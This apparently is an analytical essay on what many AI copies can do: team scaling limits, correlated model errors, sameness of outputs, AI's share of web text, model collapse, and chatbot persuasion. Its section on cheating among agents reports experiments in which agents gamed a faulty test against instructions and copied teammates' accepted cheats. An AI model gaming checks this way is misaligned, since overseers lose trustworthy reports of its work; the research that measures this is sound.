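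Amdahl's formula leaves out the extra work that collaboration creates. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes one form of this work, in which each member of a team has to rediscover the same conventions and decisions before starting. An agent working alone has to understand the project only once, so a team can be slower than a single agent.

Copies working as a team can also produce worse work than one copy alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial analysis, which splits naturally into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks that one agent already got right more than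 45% of the time.

Those comparisons gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with. That is the right test for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget, but it understates what a company with spare chips could gain by giving every copy as much computing as the single agent had.

In a test of larger groups, Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a job that is easy to divide. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not searched. In the code that both had searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

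Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to write a text-based fantasy game. As the groups grew, the share of their changes that made it into the finished program fell, steeply for the older models. Some newer models avoided this decline by keeping to their own files and hardly collaborating. All the games were poor, whether or not Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sets out the standard reply, John Gustafson's from 1988, that people with more processors usually take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. Writing posts is an extreme example. Ten thousand copies can write 10,000 posts in the time one copy takes to write one, and the only sequential step is deciding what the posts should be about. Amdahl's law therefore does little to limit a flood of content. It matters much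 more for work that a faster mind can speed up but extra minds can't, such as a long investigation or calculating how a physical system evolves, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives as an example of an inherently sequential problem.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Asking many people the same question helps because their mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone makes the same mistake, asking more of them changes nothing. Statisticians measure this with a formula that Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys in which some respondents resemble one another:

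effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The effective number, n, is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the average of the N correlated judges. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average has an error variance of σ² ÷ n for the independent judges and σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N for the correlated ones. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the formula.

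For 10,000 copies with a correlation of 0.1:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

A million copies would also be worth about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

Measured correlations between models are often higher than 0.1, even when the models come from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

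People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. Putting those figures into Kish's formula gives a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, so even a million people would be worth only about 6 to 12 independent judges. The limit for the models was 2.6 to 3.0. People therefore had a real advantage, but a much smaller one than you might expect from a million people.

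Many of these questions have no single right answer, so a model that disagrees with the majority isn't necessarily wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore compared 32 models with the full spread of human answers. Together, the models matched that spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. When measured by how varied their departures from the human answers were, they were worth four to six and a half people, so the effective number depends on what the judges are used for.

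Kish's formula can also overstate a group's reliability, because an average correlation doesn't show how often every model fails on the same question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). No vote among their answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8% of the problems. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2%, though the size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small sample. Better models may not close the gap, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to be more correlated.

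All of these groups mixed different models, and copies of a single model have even more in common. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran up to 30 copies of a small model on maths problems. When each copy rechecked only its own answer, the 30 gave about as much variety as six independent agents. When they read one another's answers, this fell to 1.8. More copies switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse, but the teams ended up no more accurate than those whose members had worked alone. Only mixing in models from other companies raised the limit.

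A low effective number matters most when people average the answers or take a vote, and less when they can pick out the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten independent attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Correlation multiplies these figures by √(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.1 the best of 10,000 is still 3.7 above the average. The 10,000 copies that counted as only ten people in a vote are therefore far more useful than ten people as a source of attempts, provided somebody can tell which attempt is best.

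### How alike the answers are

Open-ended requests, such as writing a story or a slogan, have no correct answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are instead of checking whether models make the same errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 such requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each from every model. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity of each pair, from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8.

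Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found problems with the measurement. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, and 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two or three times as often, so shared topic and format explain some of the similarity but not all of it. Neither team collected answers from people, though, and without them we can't tell how much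 more alike the models' answers are than those of human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models still used a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, and changing the prompt alone made the answers more diverse.

Anthropic also saw this sameness in agents at work. In one group, 18 of 30 agents named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Such sameness can do practical harm when copies share a resource. Agents managing jobs on a system with limited capacity all decided to check it many times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. These agents had almost identical instructions, and Anthropic expects more variety from agents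 with different backgrounds.

Someone producing content can fix sameness fairly easily. Running a hundred times as many copies with one prompt will produce much less than a hundred times the variety, but the operator can give each copy a different character, subject or audience. Sameness is harder to fix in a group of judges, because different prompts don't remove the blind spots they share. When Kohli reworded the questions and reversed the order of the options, the nine models still provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

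### How cheating spreads among agents

Copies can also become more alike while they work, by picking up habits from one another. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't finish the job properly.

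When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining their choice. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that code passing the tests would be accepted. In teams whose instructions didn't say this, 4 of 68 agents cheated. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

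The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation. On a second problem, with nothing in the record, agents that had met an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a new copy therefore removed most of the effect, which can't be done with a person who has a bad habit.

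Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no work was labelled "accepted". The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

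Warnings helped most when they came early. When an honest agent sent a warning before the cheat had been labelled in the record, only 20% cheated, but 82% still cheated if the cheat had already been accepted there. In the networks, the share that cheated was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models behaved differently. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while all 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat. Vaid cautions that this ranking may not hold elsewhere, because Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

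## How much of what people meet is written by AI

Hotz worried about what people watch and read, but most of what language models write never reaches an audience. By the higher estimates for mid-2026, they were producing 19 to 94 trillion tokens of finished answers a day, not counting hidden reasoning. Little of that ends up on the open web. An average snapshot of Common Crawl, the public web archive, has about 1.6 billion pages with at least a paragraph of text, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They estimate that 24% of such pages now contain AI writing. If each of those pages has 1,000 words, or 1,333 tokens, together they hold:

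1.6 billion × 0.24 × 1,333 ≈ 0.5 trillion tokens

Models write that much text in 8 to 39 minutes, though the pages took nearly four years to accumulate. Common Crawl covers only part of the web, but models would write even a hundred times as much text in less than three days.

Most AI output is of no use to anyone except the person or program that requested it. Someone who wants to know why their boiler is rattling reads the answer and closes the window. A company that uses a model to sort invoices gets thousands of labels, which go straight into a database. Coding agents write programs, test them and throw most versions away. Other people do read AI-written emails and internal reports, but these are on private systems that web archives can't access.

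People meet a good deal of AI writing by asking chatbots for it. About half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily, according to the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). By OpenAI's count, people were sending ChatGPT alone about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025. If each message got a 200-word reply that somebody read, that would be 500 billion words a day, or about 60 for every person on Earth. Chatbot users know that a machine is answering them, but people reading a web page or newspaper often can't tell whether AI wrote it.

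### Old pages and new pages

Bestvater and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores writing from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). In July 2026, 10% of pages scored at least 0.2, the cutoff they used.

Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages with a later publication date, the share was 35%. The two results fit together if about a quarter of all the pages are newer than ChatGPT and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

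0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% ≈ 10%

Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew Research Center warns that these pages aren't a random subset. If dated pages tend to be articles and blog posts, they may contain more AI writing than undated ones such as shop listings.

The marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles. Its study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, covers 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated January 2020 to March 2026. Graphite ran them through three commercial detectors, averaged the results and counted the articles that were mostly AI-written. Their share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

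Graphite's 50% covers articles from a single quarter, while Pew's 35% covers everything since November 2022, including months when hardly anybody published with ChatGPT. If Graphite's share rose steadily between its published figures and the number of articles stayed the same each month, the average since ChatGPT's launch would be about 39%, close to Pew's figure.

The highest count comes from Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing. In *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, Law (2025) reports on 900,000 English pages, each from a different site, that the company's crawler first found in April 2025. Of these pages, 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% were entirely AI, and 25.8% were entirely human. Between 14% and 18% were more than 70% AI, depending on whether the percentages in Law's breakdown refer to mixed pages or to all pages.

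Ahrefs doesn't report how often its detector finds AI text in pages from before ChatGPT. The omission matters more for the count of pages with "any AI" than for the other counts, because a few misjudged sentences can cause a human-written page to be classified as mixed. Ahrefs also took one page per site, so a hobbyist's site counts as much as a national newspaper's.

| Study | Pages | What counts as AI | AI-written share |
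|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Signs of AI writing or substantial editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Signs of AI writing or substantial editing | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited text | 32.8% |
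| Graphite | English articles from early 2026 | Most of the text | 49.9% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any of the text | 74.2% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | All of the text | 2.5% |

All the figures except Ahrefs' come from Common Crawl, which misses a lot of human writing. Some paywalled newspapers and magazines block it, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out, so the true AI-written share may be lower.

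### Why two counts of one archive differ threefold

Publication dates can't explain the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found on English-only pages. Both teams used Open Pangram and the same archive, a month apart.

One difference is that Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's mistakes. If p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of AI pages that the detector catches and f is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then:

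flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Pew's detector wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. On collections of English AI text that it hadn't been trained on, Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 72.5%. Applying both figures to Pew's result gives:

(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.725 − 0.01) ≈ 12.6%

That is still far below 32.8%. Missed detections alone would explain the gap only if the detector missed about 72% of the AI pages in Pew's sample.

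The teams also prepared the pages differently. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other standard site text. Pew ran the detector on the whole body text, where menus and notices could dilute a few AI-written paragraphs. The teams also used different cut-off scores. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 at the cut-off Visokay and colleagues used, compared with about 1% at Pew's. A looser cut-off catches more AI writing but raises more false alarms, which the statistical model is then needed to remove.

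The false alarm rate was highest on bilingual pages, at 28.5% of those from before 2022. False alarms also clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. To help separate real AI text from such errors, Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages. It judges how predictable a text is to a language model. The two detectors' false alarms were unrelated, since the number of pre-2022 pages flagged by both was 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected by chance.

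The correction implies that about 2% of pages had AI text in December 2021, when hardly any could have, so the 24% for August 2026 may be a little high. But the two detectors tended to miss the same AI texts, which pushes the estimate down.

Pew checked its results against Pangram's commercial detector and got similar totals, but it had chosen its cut-off of 0.2 to match that detector, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent check would be. Pew's 10% is best read as a cautious minimum for English pages of every kind. The 32.8% is probably a better estimate for pages with a substantial amount of text, if light AI editing counts as AI writing.

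Detector errors matter much less for Graphite's result. Its three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. To measure missed AI articles, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each, and on average each detector missed fewer than 2% of them. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the 49.9% only to 49.6%. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had then edited. An earlier version, Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used one detector with a false alarm rate of 4.2%, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

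The studies also seem to disagree about whether AI writing is still spreading. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) took Graphite's plateau as a sign that AI had not taken over. But Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. Growth on .com sites also sped up in Pew's data, from 1.2 points between the two halves of 2025 to 2.7 points in the following half-year.

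If AI writes half of new articles, new pages will keep raising its share of all pages, but more and more slowly as that share nears half. So the acceleration must have another cause. Website owners may be using AI to write pages that aren't articles, or to rewrite old pages. Visokay and colleagues found that about 79% of the increase was on the least-linked sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local groups and individuals. Their examples include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, which need few articles.

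### Newspapers, science and peer reviews

AI text is less common in newspaper articles than in new web articles overall. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and Pangram flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Small local papers used AI most, and it was common in weather and technology coverage. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text, and many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent public figures.

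The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of authors had disclosed no AI use. Flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims, though AI may not be the whole reason, since small newspapers have fewer people to check facts.

Researchers often estimate AI use in scientific papers across a whole field instead of judging papers one by one. They measure how often certain words appear in papers from before ChatGPT and in AI prose, then calculate what mixture of the two would match recent papers. For its sample of AI prose, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) used abstracts from before 2023 that GPT-3.5 had rewritten.

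Using a similar method, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) reports traces of AI in 20% of astronomy papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The count includes papers whose authors only used a model to fix the grammar in a single section. The figures therefore show how many astronomers use AI for wording, not how much of their text or research AI produces.

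The choice of method can affect estimates of AI use more than the year studied. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 52% of full biomedical papers and 31% of abstracts from 2024 had AI help. Earlier studies compared the expected and actual frequency of marker words and reported 12% to 16% for the same year. Marker words can also go out of fashion. In astronomy, "delve" peaked in 2024 and has fallen back towards its old level, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Tracking "delve" alone would therefore give the false impression that astronomers were using AI less.

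Peer reviewers use AI too. In November 2025 Pangram ran its detector on about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, and flagged 21% as entirely AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use.

### What people read and play

All these figures measure supply, which can differ greatly from what reaches people. The difference is clearest in music, because a streaming service can count both uploads and plays. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) says that the French service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

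Even that small share consists largely of bots. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had arranged automated plays to collect royalties. For its whole catalogue, the figure was 8%. If 85% of AI streams are fake, genuine listening to AI tracks comes to:

15% × (1% to 3%) = 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams

AI can supply half of new music and get less than 0.5% of the listening. Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, so the low share doesn't show that listeners dislike AI music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low number of plays to this exclusion.

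Deezer (2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from rival platforms in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey of streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had no such tracks. The survey didn't cover the same people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many listeners don't know they have AI-generated music in their libraries.

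Having one AI track doesn't mean that someone listens to much AI music. If each library held 1,000 tracks and AI tracks were scattered among them at random, fewer than one track in a thousand would need to be AI for 57% of people to have at least one. False alarms could also account for some of the 57%. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks, but at exactly that rate, nearly 10% of people with 1,000 human-made tracks would have at least one flagged by mistake. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is common.

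Search engines filter the web pages people see. *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) examined about 150,000 pages from the top ten Google results for a large set of searches in June 2026. Among pages in the top three places, 18% were more than half AI-generated and 9% were at least 80% AI-generated. The share of pages that were at least 80% AI-generated rose from 8.4% in first place to 11.7% in tenth. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports that an earlier Graphite study found that people had written 86% of top Google results and 82% of the pages that chatbots cite.

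Graphite concludes that AI articles mostly don't appear in search, since they make up half of new articles but only about 14% of top results. However, search results also include pages from before ChatGPT. AI's share of all English pages is somewhere between 10% and 33%, so a share of 14% to 18% in search results isn't obviously low.

Law's comparisons between pages are more informative. Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of pages that were at least 80% AI-written. Pages that were less than half AI-written appeared in search results two to three times as often as the others. Google may be reacting to quality rather than to AI itself, as Law believes, or the sites that rely most on AI may be newer and less well known.

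Links between sites give another rough estimate of exposure. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which approximates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each one. In the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages are AI-written, compared with 27.5% in the least-linked group. Someone clicking at random would spend about 30% of their time in the central group, although it holds only 2.7% of pages. Weighting each group by that time instead of its number of pages lowers the overall AI-written share from 24% to between 16% and 21%, a range that allows for uncertainty about the groups in between. Real people don't click at random, and they spend much of their time on social media and in private messages, which Common Crawl barely covers.

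### Models that learn from other models

Developers train new models on text from the web, which now includes the output of earlier models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that repeating this can ruin a model, an effect they called model collapse. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists "Model Autophagy Disorder" and "Habsburg AI" as other names for it.

Collapse begins with things that are rare. Suppose that a turn of phrase appears in one sentence in 10,000, and that each new model learns only from 10,000 sentences written by the one before. The chance that none of those sentences contains the phrase is:

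0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37%

A simple model won't write a phrase it has never seen, so later models trained on its output can't learn the phrase either. Over many generations, this removes more of the unusual material and leaves the most typical. Each model also makes errors, because no model fits its data exactly, and the next model learns those errors as if they were facts.

In the best-known experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. When they gave each generation a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, quality fell only slightly.

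Real developers don't throw away human text after each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), and worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relationship to data. If e is the error of the first model, then after n generations:

- Replacing the old data each time gives an error of n × e.
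- Adding the new data to the old gives an error of at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65e.

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if each new batch of AI data replaces the earlier data, but about 1.5 times as large if it is added to the earlier data. By then, the latest batch is about a tenth of the total, so its errors have little effect. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

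The web resembles the second case, since old pages mostly stay up and Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots. But AI text can still do harm when data accumulates. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found, using another simplified model, that even a small, fixed fraction of poor synthetic data can prevent further improvement, however much data developers add.

Tests on language models suggest that the effect of training on AI text depends on the kind of text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures. With a large amount of data, models trained on one third AI-rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style passages written from scratch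 by an AI did notably worse. An AI writing from scratch adds only what it has already learned, without the information that rephrasing preserves from the original text.

Businesses don't prepare the pages they publish to attract search traffic with this kind of care. Even so, models improved rapidly between January 2025 and August 2026, while AI's share of Common Crawl pages rose from about 11% to 24%. This much AI text on the web hasn't stopped progress, but it may still have done harm that developers offset by filtering their data and increasingly training models on problems with checkable answers.

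Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein raises a different problem in Axios' 2026 article. Models are capable because people put so much on the web without AI's help, and Klein asks what future models would learn from if people stopped. A page that restates ten others may not harm the next model, but it adds no new information. If its author would otherwise have written up something they had discovered, that is a loss a detector can't measure.

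### AI's favourite words in human speech

People also learn from models. Web writing has clearly moved towards AI's habits. Em dashes became about twice as common between early 2023 and early 2026 on the dated pages that Bestvater and colleagues studied. Most of that increase could be AI text. Speech is a better test of whether people's own language has changed, because few people read a chatbot's words aloud in conversation.

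In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied whether ChatGPT has influenced how people speak. They had ChatGPT rewrite human texts to identify words it uses much more than people do, then looked for those words in recordings from before and after its release. The version revised in July 2026 covers 737,083 hours of podcasts and includes an experiment with 496 people.

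Some words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT's release, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The researchers instead used a method from economics called a synthetic control. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they combined other words into a weighted average that had followed the same trend before November 2022. That average estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT, and any later gap between that estimate and the word's actual use is the apparent effect. Earlier versions of the study, which also covered academic talks on YouTube, found an abrupt increase in the use of words such as "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous".

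Some hosts and lecturers may have been reading from scripts that AI helped write, so its words could appear in recordings even if nobody's own speech had changed. Lectures are more likely to be scripted than conversational podcasts, so the podcasts give stronger evidence. In either case, the change is small, only a few fashionable words. It shows that people can pick up a model's word choices, but not that they adopt its opinions.

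If people are adopting AI's vocabulary, detectors based on vocabulary will become less reliable. The biomedical study's estimate depends on how scientists would have written in 2025 without AI, which the researchers have to infer from older papers. A biologist who has picked up "underscore" from colleagues but writes without AI would still raise the estimate. The astronomy study checks its word patterns each year against papers whose authors say they used a model, which helps it track changes in the models' style. It can't do the same for human style, because a paper that doesn't mention AI may still have been written with its help.

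## Whether more AI content changes what people believe and watch

Hotz feared a much bigger change than people picking up a chatbot's favourite words. His third claim was that people can't withstand content with a hundred humanities of intelligence behind it, which could mean a hundred times as many posts and videos or a hundred times as much thought in each. Research on attention and misinformation helps to test the claim about quantity, and experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds help to test the claim about thought.

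### More words than people can read

The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so the more there is, the more they have to leave unread.

The most that humanity could read is easy to estimate. In 2019 the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. If everyone read at that speed for 16 hours a day:

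238 × 60 × 16 ≈ 228,000 words per person

228,000 × 8.3 billion people ≈ 1.9 quadrillion words a day

People speak about 106 trillion words a day, so a hundred humanities of speech would be 10.6 quadrillion words a day. Even if everyone on Earth gave up work, meals and conversation to read, they could read only about 18 humanities of speech, leaving at least 82% of the words unread.

In practice, that point comes much sooner. If everyone read for two hours a day, they could take in about 237 trillion words daily, slightly more than two humanities of speech. By the higher estimates for mid-2026, AI was writing 14 to 70 trillion words of finished answers a day, or 6% to 30% of that amount. Another tenfold increase could fill all of that reading time.

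Past that point, extra text can affect people only by changing which texts reach them, and the gain from having more to choose from may be modest. Text that no person reads can still affect people if a chatbot finds it and repeats its content.

### Supply and demand for misinformation

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that the point about attention also holds for false stories. A larger supply of misinformation, they wrote, would spread further only if people wanted more than they could find, or if its producers were running short. They found no evidence of either. Making up a story was easy long before AI, and many false posts already went unnoticed.

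A small group of very active users consumes most misinformation. These users tend to distrust institutions or hold strong party loyalties, but they have no special access to misinformation. Similarly, conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

The essay also points out that AI can improve reliable news as well as false stories. Because people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh the improvement in reliable news.

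The 2024 elections were the first big test of this argument. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) concluded that the large effects many had predicted didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is good evidence against a catastrophe, but it can't rule out a shift of a percentage point or so, which would be hard to detect without an experiment. The tiny audience for AI music on Deezer also fits the argument, though Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations.

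The argument works less well for chatbots. It concerns published stories that people have to come across, whereas people open a chatbot for help with something. A chatbot that slants its answers can mislead people who never went looking for misinformation. The 2023 essay considered chatbots that befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative".

Most of the essay's evidence also came from rich democracies, and the essay acknowledged that the effects might be worse elsewhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the risks for Africa. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still doubts that AI will swing elections soon and worries more about a steady loss of trust in institutions.

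### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

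A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference was 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The average effect across everything the researchers tried was 9.4 points. The table shows how much different changes added.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
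| A hundred times as much training compute | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

The figures for training compute come from a line fitted to models of different sizes. The figure for a hundredfold increase comes from extending that line well beyond the largest model tested.

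Choosing among replies is the closest test of Hotz's idea, because it puts more computing into each message. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one the second model scored highest. With this method, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, at least as good as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

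Writing more candidate replies would bring diminishing returns. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the scoring is perfect, the best of 12 replies is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,200 is about 3.3 above. Writing 100 times as many replies would only about double the gain. A system that planned a whole conversation might do better than one that chose each reply separately, but these experiments didn't test that.

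Facts mattered more than psychological technique. Models that used moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

The claims could persuade people without being true. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims didn't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to make things up produced more of them without making it more persuasive. Models probably make more false claims when told to supply many facts because they run out of accurate ones.

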